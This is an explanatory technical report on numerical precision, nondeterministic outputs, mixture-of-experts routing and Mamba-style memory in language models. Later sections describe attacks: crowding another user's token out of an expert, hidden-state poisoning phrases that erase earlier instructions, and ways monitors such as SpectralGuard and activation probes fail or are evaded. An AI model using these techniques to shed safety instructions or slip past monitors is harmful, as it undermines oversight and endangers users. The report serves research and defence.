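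The problem starts with Adam, the usual training algorithm, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This division causes the average of the output weights across the vocabulary, which would otherwise stay constant during training, to drift. All the logits can then rise or fall together. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

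Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it can change the output in bfloat16, where the gaps between storable numbers widen as the numbers grow. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three logits rise by 1,000, they all round to 1,000, because bfloat16 stores only multiples of 4 in that range. The weights are then 1/3 each.

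One experiment tested this explanation by training small models on about 28 times the usual amount of text and varying only the precision of the output layer. Models that stored and computed this layer in bfloat16 failed first, and those that stored its weights in 32 bits but computed in bfloat16 failed later. Models with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable in all five runs, even though their logits grew too. This is good evidence that rounding, rather than the growth itself, causes the failure.

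A 32-bit output layer requires a lot of computation, because it is one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model. Three remedies that require less computation also prevented the failure in all five runs: penalising large logits, subtracting the average output weights after every training step, and training the output layer with a simpler algorithm that doesn't rescale each weight's update. The researchers caused the failures by using higher learning rates than developers normally use, so it is uncertain how often such failures happen in ordinary training.

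### Different answers at temperature zero

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its softmax weight, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest logit and the answer should not vary.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that running a language model normally involves no step whose result depends on which core of the graphics processor finishes first. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. This counts against a common explanation of why a model's outputs vary between runs, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of addition.

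The batch size changes with the server's load. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. This changes how the additions are grouped and therefore how the results are rounded.

In a test of this effect, Qwen3-235B, a large language model, gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common answer appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but each choice led to different text afterwards.

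Batch-invariant code keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. In attention, for example, ordinary software might divide 1,000 keys into four groups of 250 when it needs four cores, and into fewer groups when it needs fewer. The batch-invariant version always fills groups of 256 and puts the remaining 232 keys in the last one. With such code, all 1,000 answers were identical, but it ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved its attention code.

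Identical arithmetic can also stabilise reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers. Usually one program generates the answers and another updates the weights. The two programs round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In one experiment, performance collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When both programs produced exactly the same numbers, training went smoothly without the correction.

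### Effects on benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two graphics processor types, two processor counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

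| Model and test | Bfloat16 | Float16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 set-ups means the best and worst scores were at least 17.5 points apart. The test is very short, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's scores varied far less, although more than 90% of its answers in bfloat16 differed in at least one place between set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% did.

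The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering and could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two, which gives a small difference more chances to change the text. Their two most likely next tokens also often had nearly equal probabilities. Where two of their answers diverged, one run gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, while "know" was more likely in another run. Answer length varied too, with a standard deviation on AIME that averaged about 9,200 tokens per problem for the first model in the table. This makes it hard to judge any method claimed to shorten a model's reasoning.

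A gain of a few points on a short test may therefore come from the hardware rather than a better model. A developer could also run several set-ups and report only the best score. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many answers at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars, or using 32-bit numbers if there is only one run at temperature zero. For the first model on AIME, the standard deviation across six set-ups in bfloat16 fell from 1.7 points with 16 sampled answers per problem to 0.4 with 64.

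Computing everything in 32 bits takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. An alternative called LayerCast stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It used 34% less memory than full 32-bit computation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups.

### Effects on activation probes

Some developers monitor language models with activation probes, small classifiers that detect signs of deception or misuse from a model's internal numbers. A developer usually trains a probe with one batch size and number format, but the server may use others. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews, then compared their classifications of the same examples under different settings.

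When probes were applied to the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. When they were applied to the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.8% changed, nearly all because the model had generated different text. The rate was 0.15% where the text matched and 12.9% where it differed. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size led to different tokens at that position in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered neither the text nor any of 201,960 verdicts.

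Most of these changes don't show up in a probe's overall accuracy, because about as many verdicts switch in one direction as in the other. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average. Khatri recommends counting the individual verdicts that change. For probes that read generated text, he suggests using batch-invariant code, or running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before the probe reads it. Real safety monitors face harder cases and must raise very few false alarms, so they may be less stable than these probes.

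### Reproducible but wrong answers

Batch-invariant code makes the rounding errors the same every time, but it doesn't remove them. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Each method was repeatable, but the two results differed by up to 1,669, so at least one was wrong by more than 800. This was an extreme case, in which products as large as a million mostly cancelled out.

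Khatri found a more obvious failure in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model whose internal values exceed 65,504, the largest number float16 can store. When the model ran in float16, every logit was "not a number", the code for an undefined result, at every batch size and on every dataset, so the output was reproducible but useless.

Faulty gradients are harder to notice, because training continues and the loss may look normal. Comparing the results with a higher-precision calculation can reveal them, but repeating the run won't. Chen, Dong and colleagues also suggest checking whether rules that hold in exact arithmetic, such as the score gradients summing to zero, also hold for the rounded numbers that the software multiplies.

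## Routing in mixture-of-experts models

A rounding error usually changes a network's output only slightly, but in a mixture-of-experts model even a tiny one can make the router send a token to a different expert. The experts replace the small network that follows an attention layer in an ordinary transformer. The router picks only a few experts for each token, so a model can store far more weights than it uses on any one token. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses about 12.9 billion per token. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, had this design when the paper was written.

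### How the router chooses

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, describe a typical router. For a token with the list of numbers $x$, it works in four steps:

1. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, which gives a score $s_i$ for each expert.
2. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
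3. It applies softmax to the $k$ remaining scores, which gives each chosen expert a weight $g_i$.
4. Each chosen expert $E_i$ processes the token, and the layer outputs the weighted sum $\sum_i g_i E_i(x)$.

Suppose a router picks the two experts with the highest scores, and experts A, B and C score 2, 1.001 and 1.000. It picks A and B, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If A outputs 10 and B outputs 20, the layer outputs 12.7. If an error of 0.002 then raises C's score to 1.002, the router picks A and C instead, with almost the same weights. If C outputs −20, the layer now outputs 1.9.

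An error of 0.0011 would have had the same effect, but an error of 0.0009 would have had none. The threshold is the routing margin, the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one, which is 0.001 here. The choice is safe if every score's error is smaller than half the margin, because in the worst case one score falls while the other rises. Bfloat16 stores both 1.001 and 1.000 as 1, so it loses this margin completely.

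Top-k routing is discontinuous. When two experts' router scores are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in the input can make the layer's output jump by a fixed amount, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Standard attention has none either, but a routed layer's output can jump even when the inputs are of ordinary size.

### Same model, same text, different experts

Negligible rounding errors can change which experts process a token. The best evidence comes from running one model on the same text with two programs that round differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), using a 24-layer Qwen model that routes each token to four experts per layer. They compared the experts chosen by a common training program and a common text-generation program at 6,000 positions. The programs chose different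 experts in an average of 3.69 layers per position, and they chose the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8.0% of positions.

If disagreements occurred independently in each layer at this rate, only about 1.8% of positions would have agreement in every layer. Instead, disagreements cluster, so some tokens are much more prone to them than others.

Yu and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities that the two programs assigned to possible next tokens, using a Qwen model without experts as a control. A difference of 0.5 means that one program assigns a token about 1.65 times the probability that the other does.

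| Model and position | Standard deviation of the differences | Differences above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model without experts | 0.079 | 0.003% |
| Experts agree in all layers | 0.240 | 4.51% |
| Experts differ in at least one layer | 0.343 | 10.35% |
| Experts differ in seven or more layers | 0.457 | 18.48% |

The mixture-of-experts model varied more even where the programs chose the same experts, possibly because they had chosen different experts for earlier tokens, which later tokens draw on through attention. Only 0.25% of tokens followed text on which the programs agreed completely, too few to test this explanation. Yu and colleagues call routing a major amplifier of the mismatch but not its only source.

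Ma and colleagues tested the cause by forcing the training program to use the experts that the generation program had chosen. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, on answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. Without this constraint, the two programs chose different experts in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart their probability distributions were, was 0.00154. With the same experts, it fell to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a Qwen model without experts. Different choices of experts thus explain most of the extra mismatch in this model.

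### Noise and fragile layers

Another way to test a router is to add random noise to its input. In the master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) did this for each layer of a 3-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM. Li measured stability as the number of experts chosen both with and without noise, divided by the number of distinct experts chosen across the two cases. If noise changes one of four chosen experts, three of the five distinct experts are shared, so the score is 0.6.

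Stability dropped clearly at noise levels of 0.005 and above, which the thesis describes as very small. However, the noise level is the amount of noise in each coordinate as a fraction of the whole embedding's average length. Over 1,000 coordinates, the total noise is about 16% of that length at level 0.005 and about 32% at level 0.01. The comparisons between programs are therefore better evidence than the noise tests about the effects of negligible disturbances.

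In the thesis, routers at level 0.01 were least stable in the first two of the 32 layers, the sixth to ninth, the 20th and 21st, and above all the last four. Li notes that this pattern is specific to the Granite model.

### Probabilistic routers

A standard router treats a near tie the same way as a clear win. Li also tried drawing experts at random in one layer at a time, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be drawn. Doing this in either of the first two layers clearly reduced accuracy. In most middle and later layers, mild randomness left accuracy almost unchanged and reduced the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

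Li and Wicker developed two routers that learn the amount of uncertainty in expert selection. One adds a small network that predicts a probability distribution over the experts' scores, including how they vary together. The router draws multiple lists of scores from this distribution (35 in the estimate of computing requirements), applies softmax to each, averages the results and picks the top experts. The other router learns a temperature for each token and uses it to draw experts at random. The table gives calibration error and accuracy on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

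| Router | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.252, 74.6% | 0.127, 80.4% | 0.168, 80.2% |
| Random choice, one fixed temperature | 0.107, 71.6% | 0.102, 81.7% | 0.146, 80.8% |
| Random deletion of router weights | 0.037, 73.4% | 0.064, 79.8% | 0.103, 79.4% |
| Learned temperature | 0.052, 73.6% | 0.022, 81.8% | 0.060, 79.8% |
| Learned score distribution | 0.015, 74.0% | 0.014, 80.2% | 0.054, 80.0% |

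The learned score distribution cut the calibration error by 94% on Granite and by 68% on DeepSeek. It barely changed accuracy and added about 1% to the computation. Its uncertainty also helped to detect unfamiliar questions. On Granite, its uncertainty was higher for an unfamiliar question than for a familiar one in about 75% of pairs, compared with 65% for the standard router's usual signal. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't cover long answers.

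The effect on stability is smaller. The abstract reports an improvement of 38%, but in the results for Qwen at the highest noise level, the overlap between chosen experts rose only from 0.53 to 0.61, or about 15%. The method still ends with a top-k choice, so a near tie between averaged weights can still flip. Better calibration makes the model's confidence reflect this fragility more accurately but does not remove it.

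### Why reinforcement learning suffers

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of a model's good answers more likely, and it usually uses one program to generate the answers and another to compute the gradients. If the two programs route a token to different experts, the training program computes the token's probability with experts that were not used to generate it. It then adjusts those experts' weights, while any expert used only during generation gets no update for that token.

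The mismatch can grow as training continues. In one run by Ma and colleagues, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens after 60 steps, and the run collapsed.

The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by $p/q$, where $p$ is the probability from the training program and $q$ the one from the generation program. This is right on average, but a few tokens can get enormous ratios and dominate the update. Yu and colleagues show that

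$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,r$$

where $r$ is the token's odds in the training program divided by its odds in the generation program. For $r = 7$, the ratio is 4 if $p$ is 0.5, but only 1.06 if $p$ is 0.99. A fixed cap on the ratio, such as 2, therefore mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about, even when the programs disagree just as much about others.

Yu and colleagues cap $r$ instead, at 3.3 in their main experiments, with a looser limit for tokens the model is almost certain of. On the smallest of three models, the average score on five mathematics tests was 34.8% with this method, 31.4% with a fixed cap of 2, and 31.0% with no correction. On the other two models, the method gained 1.3 and 1.6 points over no correction. It limits the damage from a mismatch, but the programs can still choose different experts.

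### Routing replay

Routing replay removes the disagreement itself. The generation program records which experts it chose for every token in every layer, and the training program reuses those choices. In Ma and colleagues' version, the training program still computes its own scores and applies softmax to those of the recorded experts, so the router's weights continue to receive gradients.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for up to 180 steps from two starting points. For training with one weight update per batch of answers, the table gives each run's best average score on four mathematics tests.

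| Method | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 |
| Capped ratio | 66.2, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2 |
| Replay | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| Replay and capped ratio | 70.1 | 69.2 |

No run with replay collapsed. Replay also prevented a collapse when the model learned to fix software, and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, from 31.8% to 38.6%. Replay's advantage over the capped ratio was large for the fine-tuned model but only 1.5 points for the base model.

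In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team found no such advantage with one update per batch. Replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve scores. Without the ratio correction, training collapsed quickly even with replay. They argue that replay has a drawback, because it trains the model to work with recorded experts when its own router might choose others. They suggest that Ma and colleagues' runs were too short to reveal this. They also suggest that their own set-up was a harder test, because it generated answers with 8-bit numbers and trained in bfloat16.

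Replaying the router's choices became necessary when Zheng and colleagues split each batch into several parts and updated the weights after each one. By the later parts, the weights have changed since the model wrote the answers, and so have the router's choices. Without replay, training collapsed early. Replaying the choices the training program made before the first update worked best with two parts, but replaying the generation program's choices was better with four or eight.

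Developers adopted replay in 2026, with varying evidence that it helps. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping the model's reinforcement learning stable. ZAYA1-8B, a model from Zyphra, uses only one of 16 experts per token, so a flipped choice replaces the layer's entire expert output. The developers also computed several sensitive steps in 32-bit precision, including the router's softmax. With both measures, the KL divergence between the two programs was 0.00013.

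Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Relax*, tested replay in their own training system and in veRL, an established one. Replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities between the programs by about 38% in both systems, but rewards rose along the same curve with and without it, so in these tests it did not visibly improve what the model learned.

How much replay slows training depends on the software. It lengthened each training step by 1.9% in Relax and by 32% in veRL, mainly because of how the systems move the recorded choices between processors. Ma and colleagues, who also built on veRL, measured a slowdown of 3.45%.

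### Full experts and other users' inputs

Routers often send many tokens to the same expert while others sit idle. To limit memory use and wasted computation, some systems set a capacity, the largest number of tokens an expert may take from one batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* gives the usual formula:

$$\text{capacity} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C\,k\,N}{n}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $k$ the number of experts per token, $n$ the number of experts, and $C$ the slack the developer allows. With 96 tokens, eight experts and two experts per token, an even split gives each expert 24 tokens. Setting $C$ to 1.6 raises the limit to 38 tokens.

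When an expert is full, the software either sends further tokens to another expert or drops them. A dropped token skips the expert, and the residual connection carries it unchanged to the next layer. Suppose two users send two tokens each, and the router picks the same expert for all four, but that expert can only take two. If the software assigns tokens in order, the first user's tokens fill the expert and the second user's tokens are rerouted or dropped. The second user's answer can then change because of what the first user wrote. This can happen by accident when a batch contains many similar requests.

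Researchers at Google DeepMind showed that someone can deliberately change a model's answer to one input by controlling other inputs in the same batch. They limited how many tokens each expert in Mixtral-8×7B could process, although the model has no such limit by default. They then used seven of the eight inputs in a batch to crowd out a token from the eighth, which asked for 1 + 1. This changed the model's most likely answer from 2 to 1. The probabilities only had to shift slightly, because the model had originally given 2 a probability of 26% and 1 about 20%.

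The attack worked when an expert could take 20% or 40% of the tokens in the batch and failed at 50% or more. Limits of 50% or more are not guaranteed to be safe, because the researchers searched for harmful inputs with a simple random method, and a better search might succeed. Removing the limit would prevent crowding but give up the savings. Shuffling the order of inputs also defeated this attack, which depended on the victim's prompt coming last. The attack worked on an ordinary design, unlike breaches of separation between users that someone deliberately builds into an architecture.

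### Router collapse and load balancing

During training, a router can start to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts receive most of the updates, so they improve faster and the router sends them even more tokens. This process, called router collapse, leaves much of the model's capacity unused. Li and Wicker cite earlier work in which routers' choices also drifted during fine-tuning, leaving some experts underused and reducing performance.

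One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts. Its gradient can conflict with the gradient for predicting text, so a strong penalty may balance the experts but reduce accuracy. Capacity limits also spread tokens across the experts, but they cause the dropped tokens described above.

ZAYA1-8B instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score before the router chooses. Training lowers the bias of an expert that receives more than an equal share of tokens (1/16 in this model) and raises the bias of one that receives less. The router can therefore choose an expert that doesn't have the highest score. For instance, if two experts have scores of 0.50 and 0.45 and biases of −0.04 and 0.04, their totals are 0.46 and 0.49, and the second expert gets the token.

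Washbourne and colleagues also replaced the usual single matrix of router weights with a small three-layer network. They report that this router had fewer balancing failures and made more confident choices than ordinary routers.

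## State-space models and their fixed-size memory

A state-space model reads tokens in order and saves memory by keeping only a fixed-size summary of them, whereas a transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier token. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a billion weights on inputs of 8,000 tokens. The transformer used 256 MiB to store keys and values, while Mamba, the best-known state-space model, used 13 MiB for its summary. Because the summary can't grow, it must eventually lose part of a long text.

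### How the memory fades

In the simplest case the memory is a single number $h$, which the model updates at every token:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $b$ sets how strongly it enters the memory, and $a$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory remains. A real layer keeps many such numbers. After $n$ more steps, a token's contribution is multiplied by $a^n$. With $a = 0.99$, about 0.7% of it is left after 500 steps, compared with 61% when $a = 0.999$.

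Earlier state-space models used the same $a$ and $b$ for every token. Mamba computes them from the current token, with $a_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$. $A$ is a learned negative number, and $\Delta_t$ is a positive step size that depends on $x_t$. If $A = -1$, a step of 0.01 gives $a_t = 0.99$ and keeps nearly all of the memory, while a step of 3 gives $a_t = 0.05$ and clears most of it. A larger step also gives the new token more weight in the memory. Mamba can therefore learn to ignore a filler word or to clear most of its memory when the topic changes.

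### The limit on copying

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove by counting that a fixed memory can't copy arbitrarily long text. Once the model has read a text, everything it writes depends on the state of its memory. Two texts that leave the memory in the same state get the same copy, which is wrong for at least one of them. A memory with $|S|$ possible states can therefore copy at most $|S|$ texts. If the text consists of $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, there are $D^L$ equally likely texts, so

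$$\text{probability of an error} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

For example, a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the memory has room for about 2,050 tokens. Beyond that, each extra token divides the best possible success rate by 50,000. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so a model could in principle store more of it.

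Transformers avoid this limit because their memory grows with the text. A transformer can copy text by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and outputting the token that followed them.

Trained state-space models such as Mamba fail well before the theoretical limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million weights to copy random strings of letters. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. When the models were trained on strings of at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. They also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model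 with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were generally slightly better than transformers of similar size at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, so a developer who compared only that score would have missed the problem.

### Tasks that suit a fixed memory

The order of the input can greatly affect a state-space model's accuracy. In another of Jelassi and colleagues' tests, the model had to find a short key in a string and report what came after it. Mamba did badly on long strings when the key came at the end, because it had to store the whole string. When the key came first, Mamba only had to store the key. Its accuracy then stayed perfect on strings longer than those in training, and it beat two of the three transformer designs. Putting the question before the document may therefore improve such a model's answers.

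State-space models use the same amount of memory and computation for each new token, however long the text is. Jelassi and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent networks, an older design with a fixed memory, tracked a changing value over long sequences and transformers did not. In Bae and colleagues' tests, Mamba continued to predict text far beyond its training length, where the transformer struggled.

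### Recency bias

Wang, Cai and colleagues prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) that a token's influence on a layer's later outputs shrinks at least exponentially with distance if every retention factor $a_t$ is strictly between 0 and 1. In the simple recurrence with $a = 0.99$, the influence halves every 69 steps. Mamba's formula keeps its factors in this range whatever the weights are, so the bias toward recent tokens is architectural in this report's sense. The researchers measured the exponential decline in Mamba models of several sizes, before and during training. Transformers also favour recent tokens, but they usually favour the first ones too.

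To test the consequences, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers that read a CIFAR-10 image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels and give their answer after the last one. They then replaced some pixels with noise. The H3 and RWKV architectures also have a fixed-size memory.

| Model | No noise | Last 32 pixels | First 32 pixels | Last 96 pixels | First 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 12.6% | 65.8% | 9.8% | 64.7% |
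| RWKV | 47.4% | 15.0% | 46.6% | 13.8% | 46.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 56.9% | 65.4% | 47.7% | 65.0% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% |

Noise in 3% of an image's pixels reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing, but only when the noise was at the end of the sequence. H3 lost far less accuracy, so the theorem doesn't determine how severe the bias is in practice. An attacker can also steer the answer. Replacing the final pixels with pixels from a chosen class made the state-space models pick that class much more often than replacing the first pixels did. Wang and colleagues expect that text at the end of a prompt could similarly override a language model's initial instructions, but they tested the attack only on images.

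### Over-smoothing and a partial repair

Retention factors close to 1 preserve old tokens, but they also turn the memory into a long running average that barely changes from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues call this over-smoothing. They prove that, under certain conditions, the largest difference between two memory states in a text of $T$ tokens is at most $1 - a_{\min}^{T-1}$ times the largest difference between the inputs to the memory, where $a_{\min}$ is the smallest retention factor. With $a_{\min} = 0.99$, this multiplier is 0.63 for 100 tokens but almost exactly 1 for 2,048, so the theorem guarantees almost no smoothing in long texts.

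In a Mamba model with 1.4 billion weights, the representations of different tokens grew more alike in the deeper layers, and faster than in a transformer of the same size. Among Mamba models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, those with more than 48 layers predicted text worse than those with 16.

A proposed remedy, polarization, fixes one retention factor at 1, so that its memory entry never fades, and another at 0, so that its entry holds only the current token. The table shows how often small Mamba models recalled the right value after reading 256 key-value pairs.

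| Fixed retention factors | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 33.5% |
| One at 0 | 36.6% | 52.2% |
| One at 1 and one at 0 | 54.7% | 81.6% |

The drawback is that training can no longer adjust how much those two entries retain. In the smallest public Mamba model, which has 16 entries per channel, they would make up an eighth of the memory. An entry that never fades also accumulates everything written to it, and Wang and colleagues note that factors below 1 help keep the memory numerically stable on long texts. Polarization doesn't enlarge the memory, so the limit on copying remains.

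### What Mamba forgets

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct a text from Mamba's memory alone. For 256-token chunks of news text, the reconstructions from a model with 130 million weights omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of the words in organisation names. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the rates were 22.7% and 12.3%. The smaller model also retained mathematical text much less well than web pages, and tweets in African American Vernacular English less well than equivalent tweets in Standard American English.

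Training data probably explains part of this pattern. In a sample of Mamba's training text, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for words such as "the" and "this". Because its memory has a fixed size, Mamba must forget something, and training influences what it forgets. Some of the omissions may be errors by the reconstructing network, which the method can't distinguish from real forgetting.

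Some of Mamba's failures arise before tokens reach its memory. A small convolution first mixes each token with the three before it, using a different weight for each position, so the result depends on their order. For instance, a three-token convolution with weights of 1, 0 and 2 gives 7 for the sequence 1, 2, 3 and 5 for its reverse. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could match a sequence of three numbers with its reverse. Mamba learned its training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, while a transformer solved the task. Mamba also solved it once the researchers added position information and a connection that bypasses the convolution. They used small models and artificial data, so larger models may not have the same difficulty.

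### Overwriting the memory

Because Mamba's retention factors depend on the input, someone who controls part of the input can make the model forget what came before. If a phrase lowers a memory entry's factor to 0.3 for ten tokens, only about six millionths of the entry survives. Later layers can't recover the loss by rereading earlier tokens, as attention layers can.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found that short phrases in ordinary language can have this effect. They gave models summaries of research papers, then a phrase, then unrelated summaries, and finally true-or-false questions about the first summaries. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights scored 0.242 without a phrase and averaged 0.09 across seven phrases. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but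 it was not much better than guessing to begin with. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, never scored below 0.98, though it had been tuned to follow instructions and Mamba had not. Adding a reminder to focus on the first summaries raised Mamba's average under attack only to 0.17.

A model that forgets in this way could lose an access restriction or a safety instruction from earlier in its input. The text that causes the loss might be in any document the model reads, and that text need not contain a harmful request.

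### Monitoring for memory loss

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) proposes a monitor that records the largest retention factor in each layer at every token and uses a small classifier to detect suspicious patterns. On 500 prompts to a Mamba model with 130 million weights, half of them adversarial, the monitor caught 98% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 6% of the harmless prompts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.961. The score fell to 0.842 against an attacker who knew how the monitor worked.

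These tests leave considerable doubt about how well the monitor would work in practice. Bonetto tested a simpler version, which monitors one layer, on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and it raised false alarms on about 70% of harmless prompts. The adversarial prompts in those tests were shuffled words and the harmless ones came from Wikipedia, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising disordered text. The monitor's theoretical guarantee also assumes that every effective attack lowers the largest retention factor, which Bonetto acknowledges is unproven.

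A second defence, *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), checks documents before the main model reads them. It runs a separate Mamba model over the text and looks for unusual internal values. On 2,483 résumés with and without inserted phrases, its document-level F1 score was 99.3%, but it fell to 91.6% when the phrases differed in structure from those in its training data. It processes 1,032 tokens per second, so a document of a million tokens would take about 16 minutes.

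### Hybrids with attention layers

Many developers now combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, which keep the whole text available for exact lookup. Bae and colleagues trained the alternatives using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows their memory use at 8,000 tokens, average accuracy on five general tests, and scores on two tasks after fine-tuning. Both hybrids have about one block with attention for every five Mamba blocks.

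| Design | Memory | General tests | Summarising reports | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 256 MiB | 52.0% | 20.6 | 51.9 |
| Mamba | 13 MiB | 53.5% | 13.1 | 36.5 |
| Hybrid, alternating blocks | 43 MiB | 54.0% | 19.6 | 51.7 |
| Hybrid, both types within a block | 38 MiB | 54.9% | 20.8 | 51.0 |

Two attention blocks restored most of the performance Mamba lost on summaries and trivia. The hybrids also found a hidden number in texts up to about 1.5 times as long as those in training, whereas the transformer failed almost completely beyond its training length. Beyond that length, though, the hybrids became less accurate when the number was in the middle. Putting an attention block at the very front made the hybrid worse than either a pure Mamba model or a pure transformer.

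A hybrid can also combine the strengths of its parts, using attention to retrieve exact information and recurrent layers to track a changing state, as *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tested such a design with 7 billion weights. It kept the full attention layers of Olmo 3 but replaced the layers that attend only to nearby tokens with a form of linear attention, which also has a fixed-size memory. This improved the score on RULER, the test of long inputs, by 14.1% at 64,000 tokens.

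NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models consist mostly of Mamba-2 and expert layers, with a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the base model scored 92.3 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, 88.3 at 128,000 and 71.0 at a million. Two models from other developers scored 52.0 and 61.7 at 128,000. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest model in the family, with 550 billion weights, generates text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three rival models of similar accuracy. NVIDIA ran the rivals on different software, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

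Attention layers protect only partly against overwriting. Le Mercier and colleagues tested Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion weights in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers. Phrases in ordinary language barely affected its answers about the summaries, but phrases they had optimised using a model's internal values made it fail. Even the ordinary phrases made Jamba more likely to obey a malicious instruction placed after them, an effect the researchers did not see in pure transformers.

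## Vocabulary entries a language model was barely trained on

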